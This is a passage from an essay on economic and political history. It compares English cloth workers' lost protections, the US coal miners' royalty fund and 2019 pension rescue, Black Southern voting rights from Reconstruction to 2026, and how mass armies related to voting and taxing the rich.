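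The apprenticeship clauses lasted one more year. The lawyer and MP Arthur Onslow, who moved their repeal, said that prosecutions had once been rare but had recently become systematic, and that in Northumberland they had reached most trades. According to Hansard's report for 27 April 1814, he compared the statute to a reptile that the courts had crushed but not killed. As with the woollen laws, attempts at enforcement made repeal urgent.

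Judging by petitions, public opinion was heavily against repeal, but Parliament repealed the law anyway. George Rose, the MP who had introduced the woollen repeal in 1809, told the Commons that about 40,000 tradesmen had petitioned to keep the law and that they had made a very strong case. Few MPs heard it, because hardly more than two or three attended the committee regularly. Cunningham puts the total much higher, at 300,000 signatures against repeal and 2,000 in favour.

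MPs were more worried about elections. In some towns a man gained the vote by completing a seven-year apprenticeship, and Rose and another member warned that full repeal might reduce the number of voters. Onslow's bill did not change the privileges of towns and guilds. The *Apprentices Act 1814* became law on 18 July.

Parliament did not go back to setting minimum wages until 1909, and then only for four low-paid trades. In the meantime, local parishes, which were responsible for helping the poor, topped up the earnings of weavers with large families. In the weaving districts of Lancashire in 1833, parishes usually brought a family's income up to two shillings a week for each person, or one and a half in some places. The payments supported people at the edge of destitution but gave them no say over machines or wages.

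### A payment on every ton

American coal miners in the 1940s had much more leverage than any English cropper. Coal powered railways, steelworks and power stations, and a national strike could start to close them within weeks. In 1945 John L. Lewis, the president of the United Mine Workers of America, asked the coal companies for 10 cents on every ton mined. The union settled for higher pay instead, as Time's *Labor Deal in Coal* reported.

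Lewis tried again the next year. During a strike in the spring of 1946, President Truman's government seized the mines, so the union bargained with the interior secretary, Julius Krug. The agreement that Krug and Lewis signed in May included a safety code, a health fund, and a retirement fund that would receive 5 cents a ton, according to National History Day's *Krug-Lewis Agreement*. The companies took over these terms when they got their mines back in 1947. Seventy years later, miners' supporters were still reminding Congress that the federal government had signed the agreement.

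In early 1950 the miners struck again and defied a court order to go back to work. The Press's *Contract for U.S. Miners* (1950) reported that 370,000 were on strike when the companies agreed to raise the payment from 20 to 30 cents. The payment reached 40 cents in 1952.

Coal was losing customers to oil, and Lewis had concluded that the industry could survive only with fewer, better-paid miners. The less visible part of the 1950 settlement was an understanding that the union would not resist mechanisation and its members would get a share of the proceeds. John David, writing in the *West Virginia Encyclopedia*, describes the same understanding behind later contracts. Lewis was thus accepting machines in return for payment, whereas the cloth workers had tried to keep them out.

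A payment per ton suited this bargain. If a machine let one miner do the work of three, a fund financed by a deduction from wages would lose most of its income, while one financed by tonnage would lose none. The tax on AI output that *Position* proposes follows similar logic.

The number of coal miners in the United States fell from about 480,000 in 1950 to about 190,000 in 1960. But the fund had problems that Lewis had not solved. Output of soft coal, which made up most of the industry, fell by about a fifth over the decade, and some companies did not pay. In one case before the federal judge Watkins, the fund's trustees sued a contractor for 40 cents on each ton mined between 1954 and 1959. In a clear example of drift, the rate stayed at 40 cents until 1971, by which time inflation had cut its value by about a third.

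Meanwhile the fund had a growing number of retired and unemployed miners to support. In 1960 it stopped paying for the health care of miners who had been out of work for more than a year, and in 1961 it cut the monthly pension from $100 to $75. In 1962 it withdrew health cards from miners whose employers had not paid the royalty and announced that it would give up the hospitals it had built in Appalachia a few years earlier. Unemployed miners in eastern Kentucky responded by travelling from mine to mine to shut down those that did not pay.

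The first miners to lose their health care were largely those who had lost their jobs, so the fund failed some of the people it was meant to compensate for mechanisation. They had little power in the union, which now depended on the miners who were still working. A shortage of money only partly explains the failure. In *Blankenship v. Boyle* (1971), a federal court found that the trustees had kept tens of millions of dollars in accounts that paid no interest, at a bank the union controlled. The trustees were running the fund partly for the union's benefit, which was a form of capture.

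### From the coal companies to the taxpayer

Courts, strikes and new contracts repaired some of this damage. In 1974 the union and the companies split the old fund into separate pension and health plans, and the contract promised retirees health care for life. Companies later closed, sold their mines or stopped signing union contracts. In 1988 the Pittston coal company cut off health benefits for about 1,500 retirees, widows and disabled miners. The strike that followed lasted until early 1990 and led the labour secretary, Elizabeth Dole, to appoint a commission on retirees' health benefits.

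Congress passed the Coal Industry Retiree Health Benefit Act of 1992, usually known as the Coal Act. Its main sponsor was Jay Rockefeller, a senator from West Virginia, and President George H. W. Bush signed it ten days before that year's presidential election. The Act covered more than 100,000 retirees and dependants. Officials assigned retirees to a former employer, which had to pay for their health care even if it had left the coal business. For retirees with no surviving employer, Congress drew on several sources, including interest on a fund for cleaning up abandoned mines.

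One of these companies, Eastern Enterprises, had left coal mining in 1965, before any contract promised health care for life. It got a bill of more than $5 million a year for over 1,000 miners. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Congress could not make Eastern pay. Four of the five justices in the majority thought the charge took the company's property without compensation. The fifth, Anthony Kennedy, thought that imposing it so long after the event denied the company due process.

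The ruling freed Eastern and other companies that had left the industry before the 1974 contract from paying, while companies that had signed later contracts still had to pay. It also limited how far back Congress could go to find coal companies to charge. As more of those companies failed, more of the cost fell to the public. In 2006 Congress began using general tax revenue for the retirees' health plans, and in 2017 it extended permanent health coverage to more than 22,000 people whose former employers had gone bankrupt.

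The miners' pension plan was also short of money. The Congressional Research Service's *Pension Benefits for United Mine Workers of America Retirees* (2017) shows that the 1974 plan had assets of $4.2 billion, enough to cover 68 per cent of its liabilities by one valuation method and 43 per cent by another. Rachel Greszler (2019), a critic of the rescue, told a House committee that the plan paid out $614 million in the year to June 2018 and collected only $112 million from employers. The Congressional Research Service's *Health Benefits for Retired United Mine Workers of America Members* projected that the plan would become insolvent in 2022 or 2023. Federal insurance would have covered part of the pensions, but the insurer for such plans expected to run out of money itself by about 2025.

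On 29 October 2019 Murray Energy, the last large company paying into the plan, filed for bankruptcy. Eight days later Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia introduced the Bipartisan American Miners Act. The bill died in committee, as LegiScan's *Bipartisan American Miners Act of 2019* (2019) records, but Congress put its contents into the spending law it passed that December.

Supporters said the Act would secure the pensions of about 92,000 miners. The Pension Rights Center's *Rescue of miners' pensions gives hope to musicians, truck drivers* puts the average pension at about $600 a month. At that rate, the $614 million paid out in 2018 would have supported about 85,000 people. The Heritage Foundation (2019), a conservative think tank that opposed the rescue, put the unfunded promises at $6.5 billion. The law allows the Treasury to spend up to $750 million a year, but the money has to cover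 the miners' health plans and some payments to clean up old mines before any goes to pensions.

The Treasury's support continues until the plan is fully funded. The retirees are much safer in 2026 than they were before 2019, because they no longer need Congress to act, only to leave the law alone. Their pensions no longer face sudden collapse, but they still lose value as prices rise, because the plan cannot raise benefits while it receives the money. American prices rose by about a quarter between 2019 and 2025, so a pension of $600 now buys what about $480 bought when Congress rescued the plan.

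If the miners lost their leverage along with the jobs in the 1950s, this protection has already outlasted it by more than sixty years. But miners still held a 110-day national strike in 1977 and 1978, and the Pittston strike led to a federal commission. If we date the loss to 1990 instead, the gap is about 35 years.

### Why one group lost and the other was rescued

The two groups differed in almost every way that might matter.

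| | Cloth workers, 1802–14 | Retired miners, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What they asked for | Limits on machines, hiring and pay | Money for pensions |
| Who would have paid | Employers and their customers | Federal taxpayers |
| How many people | At least tens of thousands, with more entering the trades | About 90,000, with few newcomers |
| Right to vote | A small minority | Nearly everyone |
| Result | Suspension, then repeal | A rescue with no fixed end date |

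The vote must have helped the retired miners, but it did not protect groups that were too small or too scattered to decide an election. Most of the people who signed petitions in 1814 could not vote. The Yorkshire clothiers who helped to unseat Lascelles still lost their laws, because their county filled only two of the 658 seats in the Commons. American retirees outside coal could also vote, yet Detroit cut the pensions of its retired city workers in 2014, and by 2019 the government had let other pension plans cut the benefits of more than 90,000 workers and retirees, according to the Pension Rights Center.

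Miners were few, but they were concentrated in states that each had two senators. Rockefeller and Manchin both came from West Virginia. Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Republican leader, came from Kentucky, another mining state, and had signed on to the 2019 bill by the time the Heritage Foundation published *6 Things Every American Should Know About Congress' Bailout*. The *Bipartisan American Miners Act of 2019* also lists senators from Delaware and Rhode Island, which have no coal mines, among its supporters.

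In March 2021 Congress offered federal money to failing multiemployer pension plans in general, which several companies in an industry share. One plan, for truck drivers, received nearly $36 billion. Those workers lived all over the country and had no senator like Manchin to speak for them, but Democrats had a majority in Congress and passed the bill without any Republican votes. The miners' senators may therefore better explain why the miners got help first, fifteen months before the others, than why anybody got help at all.

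The truck drivers' rescue also weakens the idea that Congress helps only when the bill is small. The miners' rescue was cheap. Even the full $750 million a year was about one dollar in every 6,000 that the federal government spent in 2019, and the cost should fall as the pensioners die. But critics pointed out that the miners' plan was one of nearly 1,400 multiemployer plans, and the Heritage Foundation correctly predicted that rescuing it would lead to much larger bailouts.

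*The American Miners Act of 2019* (Office of Senator Joe Manchin, 2019), a summary of an earlier bill, urged the country to keep its "full promise" to the people who had powered it. The Gloucestershire weavers had made almost the same argument in 1806, saying that Parliament had guaranteed their privileges "as a reward for long and faithful services". That promise was in an Act of Parliament, but it did not help them. A clear promise from the government in 1946 did not prevent the cut to miners' pensions in 1961 either. The 1946 promise gave the miners' allies a good argument, but the miners still needed allies with the power to act on it.

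The last explanation is wealth. The American government in 2019 was much richer than the British one in 1809 and already ran large pension and health programmes. Yet the cloth workers' laws would have cost the British Treasury very little, so poverty cannot be the direct reason for repealing them. The objection was that they would stop manufacturers from using their capital and machines as they liked. By 1950 the miners' union no longer claimed a right to restrict owners in this way. It asked instead for part of the gains from mechanisation, which a rich country can usually provide more easily than it can give up profitable machines.

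The English weavers are a small test of this idea because they asked for both. Parliament refused them a legal wage, but their parishes paid them an allowance. This is some evidence that people can keep a claim on money more easily than a power to obstruct, even without a vote, though the money may be very little.

The miners could vote, lived in a rich country and asked for money, and none of this was true of most of the cloth workers, so we cannot tell from these two cases how much each factor contributed to the miners' success. To separate the factors, we would need cases of people who lost their political power in a country that stayed rich, or of voters who asked a rich country to hold back its machines. The two cases do make it hard to believe that a statute or a promise is enough by itself to protect workers. They also leave open who would pay if every trade were in the miners' position,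 since most of the taxpayers who rescued the miners' pensions in 2019 still had jobs.

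## Black voters in the American South after federal enforcement ended

A right in the United States Constitution is much harder to remove than the cloth workers' laws, which Parliament could repeal by a simple majority. An amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The Fifteenth Amendment, in force since 1870, forbids the federal government and the states to deny anyone the vote because of race. Its wording has never changed, yet between 1890 and 1908 the southern states stopped nearly all their Black citizens from voting. As late as 1965, fewer than 7 per cent of Black adults in Mississippi were registered to vote.

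### What stood behind the amendment

About 180,000 Black men fought for the Union in the Civil War, which ended slavery in 1865. Two years later, a Republican Congress required the defeated southern states to let Black men vote as a condition of rejoining the Union. Pildes reports in *Democracy, Anti-Democracy, and the Canon* that turnout among Black men approached 90 per cent in many of the elections that followed. About 2,000 Black men held public office during this period.

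Former slaves could do little to defend these gains by themselves because they owned almost no land and employers could punish them for voting. One employer in Montgomery, Alabama, saw a labourer queuing to vote and fired him on the spot. Material support for the amendment came mostly from outside the South. Federal troops discouraged attacks on voters, and the Enforcement Acts of 1870 and 1871 let federal officials supervise elections and prosecute people who interfered with them. The Republican Party had its own reason to support enforcement, since most Black voters were Republicans and national elections were close. In 1876 Rutherford Hayes won the presidency by one electoral vote, after a dispute mainly over returns from three southern states.

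Enforcement seems to have made a lasting difference. *Was Freedom Road a Dead End?* (2025) compares places by their distance from federal troops and from offices of the Freedmen's Bureau, the agency that helped former slaves. It finds that Black people made greater social and economic advances where enforcement was stricter, and that the difference persisted until at least the early twentieth century. This is probably because Black political power led to higher property taxes, which paid for schools. The gains were smaller in the cotton-plantation areas.

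Black voters lost the protection of federal troops first. The army had been reducing its presence for years before April 1877, when President Hayes ordered the soldiers guarding the statehouses in Louisiana and South Carolina back to barracks. Most histories end Reconstruction, the period of federal intervention after the Civil War, with that order, but Black men kept voting. Pildes reports that two-thirds of them voted in the presidential election of 1880, and that half still voted in important governors' races in the 1890s. *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu 2012) cites historians who have found that federal prosecutors kept bringing election cases into the 1890s. White politicians outside the Democratic leadership also wanted Black votes. In the 1880s independents and Republicans won between a third and a half of the vote for governor.

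In 1890 the Republican congressman Henry Cabot Lodge proposed more federal supervision of elections. The House passed the bill, but Senate Democrats delayed it, and in January 1891 a few western Republicans who cared more about silver coinage helped shelve it. Democrats won the presidency and Congress in 1892 and repealed most of the enforcement laws in 1894. Republicans won a large majority in the House later that year, and in 1896 they won the presidency without carrying any former Confederate state. They no longer needed southern votes and did not restore the laws.

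### Violence and fraud, then law

In the early years, southern Democrats relied heavily on violence. The worst massacre took place in 1873 at Colfax, Louisiana, where white attackers killed at least 105 Black people who were surrendering. Federal prosecutors won some convictions, but the Supreme Court overturned them. Once Democrats controlled the state governments, they could also manipulate how elections were run. Jones, Troesken and Walsh (2025) describe officials who put polling places far from Black communities, or moved them at the last minute and told only white voters. Mississippi packed most of its heavily Black areas into one congressional district 300 miles long and 20 miles wide.

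New ballot laws disenfranchised more Black voters without violence. From 1882, South Carolina made voters put a separate ballot for each office into the correct one of up to eight boxes. One mistake spoiled all of a person's votes. Other states introduced a secret ballot without party symbols and banned anyone from helping voters, which amounted to a reading test for people whose families had been kept from learning to read under slavery.

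Poll taxes and literacy tests came later in most states. A poll tax was at most two dollars, but voters often had to pay it six to nine months before an election, and in some states they owed it for every earlier year of residence. Literacy tests usually required applicants to read part of a constitution, and sometimes to explain it to an official who could fail anyone. Some states exempted men whose ancestors could vote before the Civil War. This "grandfather clause" excluded Black men because hardly any of their ancestors had been able to vote (Facing History & Ourselves, *African American and White Voter Registration in Louisiana*, 2023).

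Most of these rules required a new state constitution or an amendment, starting with Mississippi in 1890 and ending with Georgia in 1908. Jones and colleagues argue that the fraud had to come first, because Democrats could not have won enough support for these changes while large numbers of Black men still voted. Black voter registration collapsed after the rules took effect.

| State | Black voters registered before | Black voters registered afterwards |
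|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 189,884 in 1890 | 8,615 in 1892 |
| Louisiana | 130,334 in 1896 | 5,320 in 1900 and 1,342 in 1904 |

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives similar figures for Black registration in Louisiana, which fell from 135,000 in 1896 to fewer than 1,000 in 1907. Louisiana changed its registration rules in 1896 and adopted a new constitution in 1898, so the constitution did not cause the whole fall. Mississippi's new rules also cut white registration, from about 119,000 to 68,000.

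The length of the lag depends on whether it is measured from the withdrawal of troops or from the repeals of 1894. Black voting lasted about 15 years in Mississippi and 20 in Louisiana after the troops withdrew, though it was shrinking for much of that time. In Louisiana, it lasted only a few years after the repeals. Mississippi's convention finished the new constitution before the repeals, in November 1890, while the Senate was still considering Lodge's bill.

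### What the voting laws cost

Naidu estimated the effect of the voting laws by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders between 1870 and 1920. Such counties tend to have similar soil, crops and racial attitudes. If a gap opened between two of them after only one state adopted a poll tax or literacy test, the law was probably the cause.

Each additional poll tax or literacy test reduced turnout by 8 to 12 per cent in presidential elections and by 20 to 22 per cent in elections for governor. The number of teachers per Black child fell by 10 to 23 per cent, depending on the measure, while the number per white child did not change significantly. The value of farmland rose by about 3.5 per cent even though some Black workers left. From the changes in land prices and population, Naidu estimates that Black workers as a group lost the equivalent of at least 15 per cent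 of their annual income and that landowners gained 12 per cent.

The estimates for schools and turnout are more reliable than those for income, which depend on a model of how wages and land prices adjust. The rise in land values was about half as large, and no longer statistically significant, when Naidu compared all southern counties. As a check, Naidu paired border counties with neighbours in the same state, which had the same law, and found no effect.

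Jones and colleagues disagree with Naidu about which laws mattered most. Using voting records from ten states, they find that ballot laws reduced Black turnout far more than poll taxes and literacy tests, which came when few Black Southerners were still voting. Naidu finds that the secret ballot had no separate effect on turnout. Part of the disagreement may arise because Naidu compares border counties, which cover only a fraction of the South. This comparison also misses anything that happened on both sides of a state border, including most violence and intimidation, so Naidu's figures measure what the laws added to a decline that had other causes. Jones and colleagues find that turnout in counties with large Black populations fell from about 60 per cent at the end of Reconstruction to around 10 per cent by 1912.

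### The Supreme Court declines to help

Black citizens challenged the new constitutions in court. In *Williams v. Mississippi* (1898), Williams, a Black man convicted of murder by an all-white jury, argued that the state had kept Black people off juries by keeping them off the voting rolls. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Mississippi's rules did not mention race and Williams had not shown that officials applied them unfairly. Pildes notes that the ruling worried some southern politicians because a later plaintiff might prove that officials had done so.

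Jackson Giles, a janitor at the federal courthouse in Montgomery, had voted in the city from 1871 to 1901. Alabama's new constitution gave men until the end of 1902 to register for life under easy conditions, such as having served in a war, being descended from a soldier or having a good character. Men who applied later faced stricter tests. Giles said that registrars had accepted all the white applicants and refused him and thousands of other qualified Black men, and he asked a federal court to put them on the rolls.

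The Supreme Court ruled against Giles by six votes to three in *Giles v. Harris* (1903). One reason Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave was that if the whole registration scheme was a fraud, as Giles claimed, then registering him would make the court a party to it. Under this reasoning, stronger evidence that the scheme was illegal would only weaken Giles's claim to register under it.

Holmes's other reason was practical. If most white Alabamians intended to keep Black people from voting, "a name on a piece of paper will not defeat them". A court would have to send its own officers to supervise elections, and Holmes thought it could not do that. He concluded that help with a political wrong of this size had to come from the people of the state or from Congress and the president. Nine years earlier, Congress had repealed the laws that provided such help.

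Justice David Brewer argued in dissent that Giles still had a right to a remedy even though officials had wronged many other people too. Holmes had left open a claim for damages, but Giles brought one and lost that case as well.

Holmes was probably right that an order to register Giles would have achieved little by itself. But the Court had more room to act than his opinion suggests. In 1915 it struck down grandfather clauses in a case the federal government had brought. The clauses' purpose was clear from their wording, and nobody had to supervise registration afterwards. The ruling did little for Black voters, however. Pildes writes that its main effect was to extend the restrictions to previously exempt white people.

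### Needed in the fields

Black southerners lost the vote while employers still needed their labor. Cotton was still picked by hand, largely by Black workers, and landowners worried about losing them. In 1910 North Carolina's school superintendent, J. Y. Joyner, warned that taking away what little schooling Black children had would drive the best workers out of the state.

The threat of leaving still won Black families some schooling after the parents had lost the vote. Naidu cites research by the economist Robert Margo showing that Black families moved in search of better schools, which gave counties a reason to provide schooling. In Lowndes County, Alabama, about a hundred Black farmers reportedly stayed because their children's schools were good.

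Landowners wanted low-paid workers who could not easily leave, and a Black electorate threatened both conditions. Southern legislatures passed laws that made it harder for workers to change employers, and states leased out convicts as labour. Employers could also offer workers protection from white violence in place of higher wages. Because landowners needed Black workers, they had reason to control them as well as to bargain with them. Without the vote or federal protection, workers found it hard to refuse the terms.

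Black Southerners' voting rights failed after federal enforcement ended, while their work was still valuable. The case is therefore limited evidence about what would happen if automation made people's work less valuable. It does show that keeping people in work would not necessarily protect their votes. Workers have leverage only if they can withhold their work without suffering more than their employers do.

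### How an elite can offset a change in the law

Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier model explains why a rich elite might accept democracy. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) examines what the elite does next. The South is its main example because large plantations and low-paid, coerced labour survived there into the twentieth century, even though slavery had ended and former slaves had gained the vote.

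In the model, an elite and a much larger group of citizens compete in every period to decide whether the labour market will be free or repressive. The elite can spend money on actual power, for example by bribing politicians or paying armed men. Citizens could do the same, but each is one of so many that a single contribution would hardly matter, so they spend nothing. The two sides' power is then

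elite: φ × M × θ

citizens: ω + η

Here *M* is the number of people in the elite, *θ* is what each of them spends, and *φ* is how much power each unit of spending buys. The citizens' side has two terms: *ω* is how well they happen to organise in that period, and *η* is the advantage that elections give them, which is zero in a dictatorship.

Suppose there are 1,000 landowners, *φ* is 1, and democracy adds 500 to the citizens' power. If each landowner spends an extra 0.5, the elite's power also rises by 500, and its chance of winning is the same as before. In the simplest version of the model, landowners choose to spend this much because an extra unit of spending costs the same under either system and brings the same benefit once the old odds are restored. Citizens have gained formal power, but the labour market is no more likely to be free.

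Acemoglu and Robinson then assume that overthrowing democracy takes more power than controlling its economic policy. In that case, elections may continue for a long time while the elite usually gets the labour laws it wants, an arrangement they call a *captured democracy*. Voters still decide which public services the government provides. The elite may even win on labour policy more often than it would in a dictatorship, because the chance to end democracy altogether gives it another reason to spend money on gaining power.

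Between 1877 and 1890, the South still held elections and Black communities kept some of their schools, but legislatures passed labour and tenancy laws that favoured landowners. Black men then lost the vote and their schools lost teachers. This later stage looks more like the end of democracy for one part of the population than the earlier period does.

The full offset depends on strong assumptions. If bribery and violence yield less power in a democracy than in a dictatorship, the landowners will not make up the whole difference. The model also leaves out poor white citizens, some of whom lost the vote too, and any outside government, although the federal withdrawal was central to what happened in the South. We could treat the withdrawal as a rise in *φ*, since violence became more effective once prosecution was unlikely.

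In the simple version of the model, increasing the advantage *η* can make citizens worse off, because the elite has more to fear from democracy and fights harder to avoid it. The elite gives up only when *η* becomes very large, and democracy then becomes permanent. By this reasoning, a right with moderate backing might provoke its opponents without being strong enough to stop them.

### How the vote came back

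Between about 1910 and 1970, some six million Black people left the South for northern and western cities. They could vote there, and by the 1940s both parties were competing for their support in large states. Politicians who needed Black votes in Chicago or Detroit had a reason to care about Black voters in Alabama.

Lawyers meanwhile challenged the South's voting rules in court, one at a time. Democrats almost always won southern elections, so their primary usually decided the winner, and many states excluded Black voters from it. The Supreme Court ruled against these "white primaries" in a series of cases between 1927 and 1953, the most important in 1944. Black registration across the South rose from about 3 per cent in 1940 to nearly 30 per cent in the early 1960s.

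Officials responded by reviving old restrictions they had not needed while the primaries were closed, which shows that either side can revive an unused law. Louisiana's constitution allowed registrars to reject people who could not interpret a passage to their satisfaction, and in the 1950s some registrars began to use this power systematically. *Suppressing Black Votes* (Keele, Cubbison and White, 2021) finds that Black registration fell by nearly 30 percentage points in the parishes that did so, with little effect on white registration.

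In March 1965 state troopers beat civil rights marchers at Selma, Alabama, in front of television cameras, and Congress passed the Voting Rights Act that summer. The Act suspended literacy tests in much of the South and let federal officials register voters. It also required places with a record of discrimination to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. Congress had now provided the supervision that Holmes said a court could not. In Mississippi, Black registration rose from 6.7 per cent of eligible adults before the Act to about 60 per cent in 1967.

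Machines may also have made it easier to restore Black voting rights. They picked less than a tenth of American cotton in 1950 and nearly all of it by 1970. Landowners who needed fewer workers had less to gain from controlling them. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, this gives landowners less reason to spend money on keeping power. If so, Black farm workers recovered the vote partly because their labour had become less valuable to the people who had disenfranchised them. But by then many Black Americans had jobs and votes elsewhere, so Black Americans still had some leverage when these workers recovered their rights.

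Once Black southerners regained the vote, southern politicians had their own reason to protect it. In *Voting Rights, Deindustrialization, and Republican Ascendancy in the South*, Wright (2020) describes about 25 years of competitive elections in which Democrats depended on coalitions of Black and white voters. Wright finds that white southerners also gained economically from the change.

### What the surviving text contributed

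The Fifteenth Amendment had the same wording in 1904 as in 1965, so the wording cannot explain when Black southerners lost the vote or got it back. Migration, protest and the parties' need for votes explain the timing much better. Cross-country research on written constitutions also gives little reason to expect that writing a right into a constitution is enough to protect it.

Because the Fifteenth Amendment prohibited states from denying people the vote because of race, southern states excluded Black voters with poll taxes, literacy tests and complicated ballots. These rules also excluded many poor white people, which gave some white southerners a grievance against them but did not protect Black voters.

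The Fifteenth Amendment probably saved the civil rights movement years of work, and perhaps a defeat, but only after the movement had enough support from powerful allies to use it. The amendment gives Congress the power to enforce it by law, and the Supreme Court relied on that power when it upheld the Voting Rights Act in 1966. Without it, Congress could still have regulated federal elections, but its authority over state and local ones would have been weaker. A new amendment would have been slow and might have failed, since any 13 states can block one and the former Confederacy alone has 11. It would still have been possible, as the states ratified an amendment in 1964 that banned poll taxes in federal elections.

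### The Voting Rights Act since 2013

In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula that decided which places needed federal approval for new voting rules. The formula used election data from the 1960s and early 1970s, and Congress had renewed the Voting Rights Act in 2006 without updating the formula. This drift gave five justices a reason to end a protection that Congress had recently voted to keep. Congress could write a new formula but has not. Billings, Braun and colleagues find that Black turnout fell relative to white turnout after the ruling, mainly in counties with larger Black and Hispanic populations.

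Black voters could still sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in voting nationwide. In 1982 Congress had extended it to rules with discriminatory results, regardless of motive. Courts used it to require election districts in which Black voters could elect the candidates they preferred. After one such case, Louisiana drew a second majority-Black congressional district in 2024.

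On 29 April 2026, the Supreme Court struck down that map by six votes to three in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Court held that Section 2 had not required the second district, so Louisiana had no sufficient reason to consider race when drawing it. The law professor Pamela Karlan argues in Just Security that the ruling reduces Section 2 to a ban on deliberate discrimination, which the Constitution already forbids. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent, quoted in NOTUS, called the ruling part of the "now-completed demolition of the Voting Rights Act".

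The effects of *Callais* soon reached Mississippi, where Black voters had won a case over the districts used to elect the state's supreme court. Special elections under a fairer map were supposed to follow, but Bedillion (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win in Mississippi* that the ruling undid the victory.

Unlike in 1904, Black southerners can register and vote in large numbers, and no state has brought back the literacy test. The present danger is closer to that of Mississippi's 300-mile district, which limited how many seats Black men's votes could win without stopping them from voting. State voting rights acts are one of the few remaining safeguards, according to *The Supreme Court has left limited alternatives for protecting minority voting rights* (Wang, 2026). Virginia has had one since 2021, but most former Confederate states have none.

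## Voting rights and welfare after the end of mass armies

Many scholars think that governments in the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries needed millions of soldiers and so had to offer votes, heavier taxes on the rich and social benefits in return. But about 380,000 Black Americans served in the First World War, and most of those from the South went home to states that would not let them vote. Most established democracies have since ended conscription or cut it back, within a few decades of each other, and their citizens lost one kind of leverage as a result. If the protections depended on the army's need for men, they should have weakened afterwards.

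### Votes for soldiers

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) traces the theory back to a pamphlet from Athens in the fifth century BC. The pamphlet's unknown author thought it fair that poor Athenians had political power, since they rowed the city's warships.

Modern governments have sometimes explicitly tied the vote to military service. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to men of 19 who had served in the war, and took it away from many conscientious objectors for five years. Belgium gave the vote to the widows of soldiers killed in the war. In the United States, campaigners during the Vietnam War argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote, and in 1971 the states took just over three months to ratify an amendment lowering the voting age from 21 to 18.

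The link between conscription and the vote has many exceptions. Prussia adopted universal conscription in 1813, yet from 1849 until 1918 it gave richer men's votes more weight in parliamentary elections. France gave all men the vote in 1848 but let some social groups avoid military service until 1905. American, French and German women won the vote although no government had drafted them. The need for soldiers may have sped up some reforms, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for extending the vote.

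Onorato and colleagues find that democracies at war had about 1.3 percentage points more of their population in the military than other states did, after allowing for wealth, population and other differences. Either a bargain between rulers and soldiers or a greater willingness among voters to fight for a government they had chosen could produce this pattern.

### Railways, missiles and the size of armies

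Before railways, an army could not grow much beyond what the surrounding farmland could feed. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed put. Trains could bring food, ammunition and replacements from hundreds of miles away, and the telegraph let generals command widely spread forces. Governments could then use millions of soldiers, and they needed conscription to find them.

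Onorato and colleagues tested this explanation with data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Their main analysis covers 443 cases, each of them one country in one year of war.

| Century | Average size of wartime forces | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

The peaks were much higher than the averages. France had more than five million people in its forces during the First World War, over 15 per cent of its population.

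The study compares each country's forces before and after three dates. After 1859, when France became the first country to make significant use of railways in a war, armies were about 2 million larger and included 2 percentage points more of the population. After 1970, when cruise missiles were becoming practical weapons, the share of the population in the military fell by 2 points, roughly to its level before railways. The French Revolution of 1789, which many scholars credit with inventing the mass army, made no significant difference across the thirteen powers.

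The evidence that railways enlarged armies is strong. An extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, even when the researchers excluded both world wars. The evidence that missiles shrank armies is weaker, because great powers have fought few wars since 1970 and the link disappears when the world wars are excluded. Countries that acquired cruise missiles were also not significantly more likely to give up conscription. Mass armies did shrink, but we can be less confident about which weapons were responsible, because these countries were acquiring nuclear weapons and other long-range weapons at the same time.

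Citizens lost their military leverage before the draft ended. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960, the United States in 1973 and France around 2000. Germany suspended conscription in 2011, when it was calling up only a minority of its young men each year. For Britain, which has the most complete data, a statistical search for turning points dates the end of the mass army to 1954.

### Conscripting wealth

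Most of the careful testing has concerned taxes. Scheve and Stasavage (2015), in *Taxing the Rich*, collected top income tax rates in 20 countries from 1800 to 2013. The top rate applies only to the highest slice of a rich person's income, so it overstates the share of their whole income that the rich pay, but it generally rises and falls with their real tax burden.

The First World War sharply raised top tax rates in the countries that mobilised for it. In *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's book, Hemel reports that the average top rate in these countries rose from 4 per cent in 1913 to 63 per cent in 1920, while in other countries it rose from 10 to 17 per cent. The gap was smaller in the Second World War, when countries that stayed out also raised their rates sharply. Scheve and Stasavage estimate that, over the whole period, a mass war added 15 to 17 percentage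 points to the top rate.

Extending the vote to all men had no such effect. In 1900 the average top tax rate was lower in countries where all men could vote than in those where some men could not. Scheve and Stasavage reached the same conclusion about inheritance tax in a 2012 article, which matters because even a weak government could collect that tax. This is evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson's simplest model, in which poorer voters use their votes to tax the rich.

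But elections may have helped soldiers win the concessions they had the leverage to demand. In one version of Scheve and Stasavage's analysis, a mass war raised the top tax rate by about 24 percentage points in countries with competitive elections and by about 1 point elsewhere. In a second version, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance.

Wartime governments' need for money does not by itself explain why they taxed the rich more heavily, since they could have raised everybody's taxes evenly. In Britain, the total tax burden on an income of £100 a year rose from 5.4 to 9.9 per cent between 1913 and 1918, while the burden on £10,000 rose from 8 to 42.5 per cent. The countries in the worst financial trouble were also not the ones that taxed the rich most.

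Scheve and Stasavage think countries taxed the rich more during mass wars for reasons of fairness. People argued that if the state conscripted poor men to fight, it should also make rich men give up some of their wealth. Canada's finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May, unions and the left called for the "conscription of wealth", and an income tax bill followed in July. In Britain's Parliament, the share of claims about fair taxation that presented higher taxes as making up for some other unfairness rose from under 6 per cent before the war to 62 per cent during it.

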